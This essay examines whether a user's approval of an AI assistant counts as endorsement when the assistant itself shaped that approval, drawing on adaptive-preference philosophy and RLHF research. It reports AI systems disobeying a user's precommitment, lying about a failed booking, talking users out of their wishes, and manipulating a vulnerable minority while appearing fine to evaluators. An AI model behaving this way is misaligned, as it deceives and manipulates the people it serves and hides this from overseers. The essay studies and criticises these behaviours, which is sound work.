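# Telling Genuine Endorsement of AI Influence from Adaptive Preference

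## How an AI can shape the approval by which it is judged

An AI assistant that advises someone for months can change what that person wants, and with it what they think of the advice. This complicates AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act as people would want, because the usual evidence of success is approval, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating, or a statement that the guidance helped. Approval is harder to interpret when the assistant itself has brought it about. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, that of adaptive preference. An adaptive preference is one that a person has because it fits the options they face, where that fit seems to cast doubt on the preference's authority.

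In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant ignores her original request and supports a routine of fast food. Alice ends up content with the food and with the assistant. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that her satisfaction is real, and then ask whether the assistant is aligned if Alice would, at the start, have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative.

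Nobody in this story misreports a feeling, so a more careful survey would not help. Approval normally counts as evidence because people are more likely to approve of an assistant that serves them. Alice's assistant gained her approval by means other than doing what she asked, and to that extent her approval no longer indicates whether it served her. The deeper difficulty is that, if serving Alice means satisfying her preferences, the assistant fails by the preferences she started with but does well by her current ones, which its own conduct helped to shape. The puzzle is under what conditions a person's approval of an AI still counts in the AI's favour when the AI caused it.

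If a person's approval were enough to justify an AI's influence on her, any influence thorough enough to win that approval would be justified. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who wants his AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If the system showed them anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist and always want to see them. Few people would take the converted Bob's gratitude as proof that the system had treated him well.

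The fact that an AI caused someone's approval is not enough to discount it. When a pupil comes to love a subject through a good teacher's work and thanks the teacher, we do not usually discount the thanks because the teacher produced the taste. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots offer. They also construct a case parallel to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her and she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. The two cases are mathematically identical, including the numbers for how much each person likes or dislikes what the AI does. Yet many readers will side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, but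 the argument does not depend on sharing the intuition about her. Both people approve afterwards and the AI caused the approval both times, so neither fact can distinguish the cases.

Discounting every preference with an outside cause would also leave very few preferences to count. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that preferences depend on outside influences. People come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results in terms of survival rather than mortality, even though the odds are the same. Moral education and public health campaigns openly aim to change what people want.

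### Preference, value and influence

Economists and AI researchers both use "preference" to mean an ordering of two options. For example, Alice prefers the salad to the burger. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this ordering conveys little. It may mean that Alice is disposed to choose the salad, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better all things considered, and it leaves out her reasons. A value is a concept that a person uses to evaluate options, such as health, honesty or beauty, and it has both descriptive and evaluative content. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values.

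The distinction matters for Alice because her preference for the burger could have different causes. She may value health as much as ever but now believe, rightly or wrongly, that fast food does her no harm. Or she may care less about her health, while her beliefs about fast food haven't changed. Her orders and ratings would look the same in either case.

In reinforcement learning, *value* is a technical term for a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers often use the word in both this sense and the moral one without distinguishing them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that research on value alignment rarely tries to define values at all.

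In a formal model of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the AI done nothing. This definition doesn't require intention, and the change may be for the better. Many people abandon a diet without any help, and if Alice would have abandoned hers just as soon, the assistant disobeyed her but did not, in this sense, change what she wanted. However, nobody observes what Alice would have wanted without the assistant, and Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to determine in practice.

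An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system acts as the people it serves would want. Many such tests collect people's approval, but a test can instead measure how people change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, and then rated their belief again. The researchers slanted the cards towards one answer as well, so the experiments compare the AI's influence with that of biased written information rather than with a neutral baseline.

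### How approval trains an assistant

Developers use human approval to train assistants as well as to grade them. Lambert describes the basic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to predict the answers. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Many products also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. RLHF is now only one part of training, alongside methods that reward answers a computer can check. But no program can check whether Alice is better off with her burger, so human judgement remains the natural signal for that sort of guidance.

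The usual mathematics is short. For a given prompt, the reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

An idealised version of the last step then multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $r(y)$ is the response's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Traits that tend to accompany high scores become more common, even if nobody meant to reward them.

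*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. When training pushes only gently, sycophancy grows if responses that agree with the user's error score higher on average than responses that correct it. To check how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several responses made the assistant more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

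OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and thought the user feedback had probably amplified this behaviour, though it had changed several things at once. Users of deployed assistants have also rated risky conversations highly.

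A sycophantic assistant exploits tastes that the judge already has, and the mathematics above treats those tastes as fixed. Alice's assistant changed her tastes. Training can reward that too, provided the rating comes after the influence has had time to work. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to judging by the person's final self, because people compare responses after reading them. There is little time to change a paid rater who reads a single short response, but far more when the rater is a user in a long conversation. The assistant doesn't need a plan to do this, since training strengthens whatever preceded the high ratings.

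The clearest demonstration comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant's attempt to book a trip failed, and users marked it down if it admitted the error. The trained assistant often lied that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, an attempt to remove the desire it had failed to satisfy. In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and the simulation made those who tried it happier and more generous with later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this second setting unrealistic,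 and simulated users cannot show how often real ones would respond in the same way. The experiment does establish that ordinary training on approval can produce such strategies without anyone asking for them.

An AI can also hide harmful behaviour. In a therapy setting where only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users by cues in their background and treated everyone else properly. Average ratings would not reveal the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration either. Better alignment may make this worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people will trust a better-aligned assistant more, which gives it more power to shape their values, and that such assistants may acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable.

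### Four ways to change what someone wants

The published example includes no detail about how the assistant soothed Alice's concerns. It could have done so in several ways, and how we should judge her approval depends a good deal on which one it used.

Suppose the assistant informed her, truthfully, that her latest blood tests were normal. Her choice of meals then changes because her beliefs have changed. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call this a change of preference, but they add that methods that learn from people's feedback mix beliefs, moods and biases with preferences and cannot easily separate them.

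Or it might have persuaded her with reasons, arguing, say, that a strict diet she hates will fail within weeks and a looser one will last. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rational persuasion as persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Akbulut and colleagues add that the persuader's goals are transparent and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes rational persuasion as generally respectful of autonomy but still capable of harm. An honest argument may mislead Alice if it omits an important fact she doesn't know.

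Manipulation works around Alice's judgement or weakens it. Akbulut and colleagues include exploiting biases and misrepresenting information, and treat deception as a special case. The assistant might tell Alice that her doctors exaggerate, or bring up her loneliness whenever she mentions her diet. The boundary of manipulation is disputed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines two popular criteria, that manipulation is hidden and that it bypasses reason, and finds both inadequate. The second criterion fits guilt-tripping someone into a donation, but it would also count ordinary testimony as manipulation, because people accept what others tell them without conscious reasoning. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, how often the model used manipulative moves did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted.

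Finally, the assistant might have said nothing of interest but changed the options or habits to which Alice adjusts. For example, it puts the burger place at the top of the list, stops suggesting recipes and lets her reorder last Friday's meal with one tap. Kanwal and Tran describe how tools make some actions easy and others hard, which shapes what people want over repeated use. After a few months, Alice prefers what has become easy. This route most resembles adaptive preference as philosophers describe it. An evaluation that reads only transcripts is likely to miss it, because the assistant's messages contain no lies or emotional pressure.

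### Three tests

Sorting influence into these four kinds helps, but real assistants mix them. Even when an assistant uses only one kind, that does not settle whether the person's approval is endorsement, meaning approval that has authority because it expresses the person's own values. Philosophical work on autonomy and adaptive preference suggests three tests. The first is procedural independence, or whether Alice formed her approval without influences, such as manipulation or deception, that subvert her ability to reflect. The second is counterfactual reflection, or whether she would still approve if she knew how she came to approve and thought it over. The third is capability, or what she can still really do and choose, including whether she could go back to eating well if she wanted to.

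## What an adaptive preference is

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who based his account on the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this process adaptive preference formation and raises it as a problem for utilitarianism, which in the form he had in mind judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him from the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, which makes it hard to justify keeping them from him on the grounds that he doesn't want them. Much the same objection applies to defending Alice's assistant on the grounds that she is content.

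Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines a preference as adaptive if the person has it because she believes that certain options are unavailable, and not because of the qualities of the options she has. Ordinary theories of choice don't account for this. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes Elster's contrast between a "thin" theory of rationality, based on a person's preferences and the options open to her, and a broad theory that also covers whether her beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. The fox is rational in the thin sense because he doesn't want the grapes and doesn't pursue them.

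According to *Self-Management*, a philosophical discussion of the fable, the fox copes by changing his tastes in some versions, his beliefs in others, and the way he frames the episode in still others. La Fontaine's fox changes a belief. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) cautions against treating this as a simple mistake about grapes, because the fox did not get his belief from evidence. Being unable to reach the grapes gives him a reason to hope they are sour, but it does not show that they are.

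Enoch also asks what an adaptive preference is a preference *over*. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, and finds out that she lacks the talent to compose. If she now chooses philosophy over law, her preferences haven't adapted, because she always ranked philosophy above law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, even on the supposition that she could have been a great composer. Similarly, a fox who can't reach the grapes but still thinks they are sweet hasn't adapted his preferences if he eats something he likes less. If he could get the grapes but would probably break a leg, he can also sensibly leave them alone while still thinking they are delicious. Clear examples of adaptive preference are therefore rarer than they seem, and a person's choices alone aren't enough to identify one.

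### Learning, precommitment and character planning

Elster distinguishes adaptation from several things that resemble it, including learning. Somebody who takes up swimming on doctor's orders and comes to love it has a new preference because she has found out what swimming is like. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the preference would reverse if the missing option were restored. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that the attitudes in Elster's examples reverse quickly, and that if the grapes came within reach, the fox would soon admit he had wanted them all along. The swimmer would still love swimming if her doctor withdrew the order. Diana, who came to want her AI trainer's nudges, may likewise have learned something about how exercise makes her feel.

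In precommitment, by contrast, a person restricts their options to fit a preference they already have. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An observer who sees only that someone is content with few options can't tell whether that person adapted to the limits or chose them.

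People can also want things *because* they are out of reach. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, calls these preferences counter-adaptive. He thinks they are as much of a problem as adaptive preferences for a theory that aims to satisfy wants, since getting the thing removes the reason for wanting it. An assistant that strictly refused Alice her burgers might make her crave them more, and her complaints would then be no more reliable a guide than her contentment.

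The contrast with character planning has caused the most trouble. Character planning means deliberately shaping one's own desires to suit one's circumstances, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to take pleasure in coaching. Elster regards this as good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the way adaptation is. He notes that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people scorn unavailable options more than they need to, whereas a planner can fit desires exactly to what is possible. Adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, while planning usually upgrades what is left. But these are tendencies, and the runner and the fox are both responding to a limit on their options, so if only one of them deserves suspicion, some difference between them must explain why.

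Colburn finds three candidates in Elster's text. The first is that adaptation is a "purely causal process", while planners deliberately change their own preferences. Read literally, this can't be right, because planning has causes too, and Elster gives no argument otherwise. He may have meant that we can explain the fox's preference without mentioning the reasons the fox would give for it. Colburn thinks this is close to the truth, but it is a point about whose explanation is correct and has little to do with causation.

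Unconscious formation isn't enough to discredit a preference, though it may be what distinguishes adaptation from conscious planning. Elster describes adaptation as happening behind the person's back, but most preferences form without anyone's attention, including the desire to eat at noon or sleep at midnight. Colburn points out that if unconscious formation did discredit a preference, eating and sleeping would nearly always be failures of autonomy.

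Colburn spends longest on the proposal that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer) shape the planner's preferences. This proposal has the advantage of fitting the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's well-known theory of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. An adaptive preference would then be one we would reject if we reflected on it in that way.

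Colburn objects to this proposal with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires, and in time her wish to be obedient overcomes her reluctance. The proposal classifies this as character planning because a higher-order preference caused the change. Yet that preference may itself be an adaptation to a society that offered independent women very little. Colburn's more basic objection is that nobody has explained why a preference should have authority merely because it is about other preferences. He also describes a constantly hungry person who deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much of it as possible. She plans this consciously, but her motive is an ordinary appetite rather than a higher-order preference.

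Colburn traces all three failures to circular reasoning in Elster's account. Elster defines autonomy as whatever remains once we remove desires formed by adaptation and similar processes, so he cannot then appeal to autonomy to explain what is wrong with adaptation. He admits that he has no positive account of autonomy and offers an analogy instead, that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs. Colburn's solution is that adaptation involves covert influence, which means that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference.

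### Contentment with deprivation

A second tradition uses the same term for a different worry. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum write about people, often poor women, who are content with very little because they have never had grounds to expect more. A government that judges welfare by how satisfied people are will overlook how badly off these people are.

Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men, though the women's work was heavier, and never promoted them to the skilled jobs. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, while hers supported the children. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and saw no use in getting upset over what would not change. Nussbaum concludes that a just society cannot rely on people's satisfaction alone and must also consider what they are really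 able to do and be. She proposes a list of central capabilities for this purpose.

Elster is concerned with how a preference forms. He writes that autonomy characterises how preferences are shaped "rather than their actual content", and he allows that a morally admirable desire may lack autonomy because it came from mere conformity. Sen and Nussbaum are concerned with a bad outcome, in which someone approves of or goes along with a life that lacks something she should have. A preference can be adaptive in either sense without being adaptive in the other. The teenager who talks herself out of music has undergone Elster's process, but she may have an excellent life as a philosopher. The reverse could be true of a woman in Enoch's paper who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. If she does so because she accepts a teaching that wives should eat last, and would do the same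 if she were offered an equal share, then a lack of options doesn't explain her preference, but the outcome is just as bad.

Enoch remarks that the literature now centres on oppression, and that the fox has become a rather poor example of what philosophers discuss under Elster's term. This shift changes the evidence needed to show that a preference is adaptive. The mechanism sense requires knowing the preference's history, whereas the outcome sense requires a standard for what a person should have, and her history may be irrelevant.

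Breakey doubts that Nussbaum's cases involve preferences at all. He discusses Vasanti, another of the women she describes, who thought that her husband's abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti hated the abuse, but in Breakey's view she no longer believed that her hating it gave anyone a reason to act. He calls this resignation. Jayamma is harder to classify, because Nussbaum presents her as not even sensing that she was being wronged. Still, Breakey's point matters to anyone who collects opinions. A user who has stopped complaining because complaints never change what an assistant does has accepted its guidance without coming to like it, and counting complaints won't distinguish accepting the guidance from liking it.

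### In defence of adapting

Many philosophers think adaptation's bad reputation is undeserved. Donald Bruckner argues that people constantly fit their wants to what is available, in their careers as in their meals, and that this is often rational. He proposes a test, which Breakey takes up: an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, however she acquired it. Breakey illustrates the appeal of this view with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to get rich. Amy is now an adult, free of her parents, and she loves the game. Taking tennis away from her because her love of it had a disreputable origin would do her real harm.

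The best reply draws on a distinction that Enoch takes from Derek Parfit, between reasons that concern the thing wanted or believed and reasons that concern the state of wanting or believing it. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money is a reason to hold that belief but not evidence that it is true. Similarly, the fox will be happier if he stops wanting the grapes, which gives him a reason to stop but isn't evidence about the grapes. So when a person examines her adapted preference and is glad to have it, she may only be recognising that it makes her life easier. Enoch thinks that adapting can be an important means of survival under oppression, and he doesn't infer that it is unwise. He also doesn't think that having the wrong kind of reason makes a preference less one's own. The reply leaves Bruckner's claim about rationality partly intact, but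 it blocks a further inference that would be tempting with AI. Even if Alice is right to be glad that she no longer frets about food, it doesn't follow that the assistant was right about the food.

Breakey defends the Stoic and Epicurean view that happiness depends on having wants one can fulfil, and that it is foolish to keep a hopeless one. He calls the process of giving up such wants Hellenistic adaptation, and he distinguishes it from sour grapes. Somebody who gets over a former lover stops wanting him back, which brings her wants into line with the world as she understands it. She goes wrong only if she distorts that understanding to suit her wants, by persuading herself that nobody could ever have wanted him. Breakey says that giving up the want frees her from disappointment, the anxiety of wanting what she can't control, the nagging of the want itself, and its conflict with her other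 aims. Unlike Elster, he does not require the process to be deliberate. Somebody who tells herself to grow up, or burns the old photographs, is shaping her ends to some degree.

He also argues that adapting can protect freedom. The Stoic Epictetus taught that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so a person who wants only what is in her own power has no master. This argument is appealing when the options are fixed, but it is weaker when the person who controls them can also say which ones are fixed. One of the passages that open Elster's chapter on sour grapes is the prayer for serenity to accept what we cannot change, courage to change what we can, and wisdom to know the difference. Someone who asks an assistant whether a better diet is realistic for her is relying on it for that wisdom. If it wrongly tells her that the diet is hopeless and she gives up the wish, her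 serenity is misplaced and she is no more independent of the assistant than before.

Breakey accepts part of this. He allows that adaptation can go wrong when people misjudge their opportunities, as in Epictetus's example of girls whom men flatter until they stake their hopes on being attractive. He also limits what an adapted preference can justify. If careers are closed to a woman, she may reasonably come not to want one, and others should respect that, but her preference gives them no reason to close careers to her daughters. The same distinction applies when users have adapted to an assistant's limits and rate it highly. Developers can respect these users' choice to keep using it, but training the next assistant on their ratings would let their adjustment determine what other people are offered.

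Many disabled people say that they are content and would not choose to be otherwise, and others are inclined to attribute this to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this explanation assumes that being disabled makes a life worse, which is what disabled people's testimony disputes. The same reasoning would let someone in a homophobic society dismiss a gay person's contentment with being gay. Barnes's objection applies most strongly to the outcome sense, because the judgement that an outcome is bad becomes impossible to correct if we discount everyone who is content with it.

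One answer is that some deprivations, such as malnutrition and unequal pay for heavier work, can be identified without asking whether the people affected are content. That seems right, though it only helps with deprivations of this kind. A doctor can find out whether Alice's diet is damaging her regardless of how she feels. But suppose an assistant's influence had led her to care less about promotion and more about her garden. No medical test would settle whether she was worse off, and an evaluator who called her new preference adaptive might only be expressing their own preference for promotion over gardening.

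Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes furthest. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Two invented workers at Jayamma's kiln help show why one might agree. One came to think her low wage fair because no better wage was available. The other thinks hers is fair because an admired uncle told her that women deserve less, and she would think so in any labour market. The second woman has not adapted to anything, but if it is wrong to let the first woman's contentment settle what the kiln should pay, it is surely wrong to let the second woman's contentment settle it too.

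One reason to keep the category is that adaptation affects what a preference is evidence of. The fox would have called the grapes sour even if they were sweet, so his opinion is no evidence of how they taste. Dorsey could agree and add, I think rightly, that this holds for any opinion that would have been the same regardless of the facts. In judging AI influence, then, the label "adaptive" is most useful as a reason to find out what the approval depends on, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a verdict.

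### From the vine to the assistant

An AI assistant can be the obstacle to what a person wants, the source of the person's new attitude, and the beneficiary of that attitude, all at the same time. In the fable, the vine is only an obstacle. The grapes were not put out of reach to change the fox's mind, and the vine gains nothing from his contempt for them.

An AI assistant can narrow a person's options, though seldom as completely as a vine too high to reach. When Alice's assistant stops suggesting recipes, she can still buy vegetables, but cooking them now takes more effort than ordering a burger with one tap. By Enoch's standard, if she picks the burger because it is easier, she is responding to the effort involved and could still prefer a home-cooked meal. Her preference has adapted once she would turn down the home-cooked meal even if it were just as easy to get. The change may be gradual,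 and records of her orders would not show when it happened.

An assistant can also help bring about the user's liking for what is available. The fox had to persuade himself that the grapes were sour, whereas a chatbot can produce the consoling thought for its user and repeat it every day. When a booking failed, the travel assistant that Williams and colleagues trained questioned whether the user really wanted the trip, which is close to telling the fox that the grapes are sour.

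When a user adapts to what an AI assistant offers, the developer may keep a subscriber, and an assistant trained on ratings is pushed towards whatever preceded the good ones. A preference can be adaptive without anyone gaining from it, as when people adapt to a drought, but the gain makes the process more likely to repeat. Unlike the fox, who can't change the height of the vine by despising grapes, users who are content with less can, through their ratings, produce assistants that offer less. Who narrowed the options may also matter morally. Enoch holds that adaptive preferences fall short of full autonomy when injustice has shaped them, and an assistant that wrongfully restricts what its user can choose is a more plausible source of injustice than a natural obstacle.

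These differences let us sort the cases. Suppose an assistant can order only from restaurants that deliver and doesn't hide this, and its user gradually stops wanting the food from a market stall she used to love. If she stopped wanting it because she could no longer get it through the assistant, that is adaptation without manipulation. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, lost no options, so he was not in the fox's position. If the system misled him or exploited his biases, it manipulated him without any adaptation on his part. The failed booking involves both adaptation and manipulation, because the trip really was unavailable and the assistant, after failing to book it, talked the user out of wanting it. Both would also be present if an assistant hid the recipes so that Alice would settle for burgers, then assured her that she had never enjoyed cooking.

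Some influence involves neither adaptive preference nor character planning. If Alice relaxed her diet because the assistant truthfully reported that her blood tests were normal, or gave her a sound argument that she could keep to a looser diet for longer, she learned something. Even heavy-handed influence would count as character planning in some cases. Colburn mentions in a note a person who fails to change her own tastes and turns to an expert in covert methods. Similarly, if Alice had asked the assistant to make her love vegetables by whatever means it could find, the decision to use those means would still have been hers, even if they were hidden from her.

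In Carroll and colleagues' version of the story, nearly the opposite happened. Alice tried to close off an option, and the assistant kept it open. Healthy food was always available to her, so on the published facts her new preference is not adaptive in Elster's sense. Her precommitment failed, and she was then influenced in some way that the example doesn't specify. One added detail could make her preference adaptive. People who have failed at several diets often conclude that they can't keep to one. Suppose the assistant soothed Alice by encouraging that conclusion, and she then decided that her health had never mattered much to her. Like the fox, she would have devalued something because she believed it was out of reach, and the assistant would have helped convince her that it was. If that belief was false, the assistant would also have manipulated her.

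In the outcome sense, whether Alice's preference is adaptive depends on her health. She has health problems, and if the fast food is making them worse, she is content with a condition that is bad for her, however she came to be content. If her blood tests really are normal and stay that way, her preference is not adaptive in this sense. The assistant would still have disregarded her request, and her satisfaction with the burgers would not be evidence that she had ever withdrawn it.

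## How acceptance and approval differ from endorsement

An evaluator could mistake Alice's acceptance or approval for endorsement, as well as her satisfaction. She accepts the assistant's guidance, since she eats what it suggests, and she approves of it, since she would rate it well if asked. People can accept guidance they don't approve of, approve of guidance that leaves them dissatisfied, and be satisfied with something they don't endorse. A company can easily count accepted suggestions, collect ratings and survey its users about their satisfaction. Because these measures often rise and fall together, an evaluator may treat any of them as a sign that people want what the assistant does.

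*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI replaced one group's cancellation letter with one asking for a suspension. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the AI's letter. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. These 11 had accepted the AI's letter without agreeing with the change. The researchers asked about intentions only after the letters had been sent, so some of the 11 may not have noticed the switch. About 87 per cent of the group sent a letter of some kind, compared with 88 per cent when the AI did as people asked, so a count of completed tasks would not have shown anything unusual.

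People can express approval without being satisfied. Someone who finds an AI scheduling tool exhausting may still give it five stars because her manager reads the ratings. Ratings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the AI's conduct. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose between a human and an AI for a short supportive conversation, and some got the partner they hadn't chosen. Among participants who talked to the AI, those who had chosen it rated its empathy more highly than those who had wanted a human, though the researchers found no significant difference in how much empathy its messages contained. Those who wanted a human and got the AI were more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not rate their partner's empathy significantly higher.

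A man may enjoy every evening he spends with an AI companion, sincerely rate it five stars, and still wish he did not want to spend his evenings that way. He is satisfied, but he does not endorse the habit. Endorsement can also occur without satisfaction. If Alice's assistant had refused her burgers, as she had asked it to, she might have been irritated with it every Friday and still have thought it was doing the right thing. Endorsement is distinct from satisfaction rather than a stronger form of it, so a longer satisfaction scale would not detect it.

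### Explaining a choice one did not make

An evaluator might try to learn more than a rating shows by asking people to explain it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much such explanations depend on the choice they are supposed to explain. The experiment adapts work on "choice blindness" by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for reasons. People caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

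Wu recruited 50 people online to do the kind of task that paid raters do to train reward models. Each person made 20 comparisons, choosing the better of two AI responses. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify it in writing. Four of these pages per person, 200 in total, instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

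People objected in 18 of the 200 cases, or 9 per cent. In 42 of the other 182, the justification described the response on the page. For example, one participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. The page displayed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 69 cases, the justification fitted the response the participant had originally chosen. The remaining 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either response.

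Participants left 91 per cent of the swaps unchallenged, but this does not show that all of those swaps fooled them. Clear cases of someone defending the wrong response make up about a fifth of the total. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, and others may have noticed and kept quiet. Wu's confidence interval, from 86 to 94 per cent, treats the 200 trials as independent, although they came from only 50 people and 11 of them made all 18 objections. Language models initially coded the justifications, with manual checks on the harder classification.

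The 42 cases show that a person can give a fluent, specific reason for approving of something when that reason played no part in their choice. If Alice explains why she likes her new diet, her explanation may be true, but its fluency is weak evidence that it is. The study can't establish how often professional raters would miss a swap, because it is small and many rating tools keep both responses in view. It also doesn't show that people's original choices were arbitrary. The participants were judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake, and people in earlier studies caught a third to a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral views. Alice might well notice if someone credited her with a decision about her health that she never made.

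Accepting a swap can also change later preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices. In others, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If an assistant kept reminding Alice how much she had loved a meal she merely tolerated, she might come to love it by the same process. However, none of these experiments tested that, and in those Wu cites, an experimenter rather than an AI misled people about their choices.

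Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model, using an existing set of 160,800 pairs of responses that people had compared, not the participants' answers. Wu reversed the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random on up to half of the pairs. The gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for a small model, and about 33 per cent for a larger one. Yet reversing a tenth of the labels lowered the usual measure, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, by less than one percentage point in the smaller model. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs whose responses were hardest to tell apart did far more damage than reversing them on the easiest 30 per cent.

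Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. Reversing half the labels at random left nothing to learn, so the corrupted model's picks were no better than random ones, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. But the scores that the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Both models were much smaller than those that companies use, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. The errors were also random, whereas those caused by an influential assistant would all lean in its favour, and collecting more ratings would not average them out.

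Replacing human judges with language models brings its own problems. Wu tested fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, and most detected the error when told they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. But when the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice, called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering, the models typically switched about nine times out of ten.

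### Desires about desires

The man with the AI companion has a desire and also an attitude towards that desire. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built their accounts of autonomy on this distinction in the 1970s. A first-order desire is for something like a burger or an evening with a chatbot. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as a wish to stop craving burgers. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. On his view, a desire is her own if she has a second-order volition in its favour.

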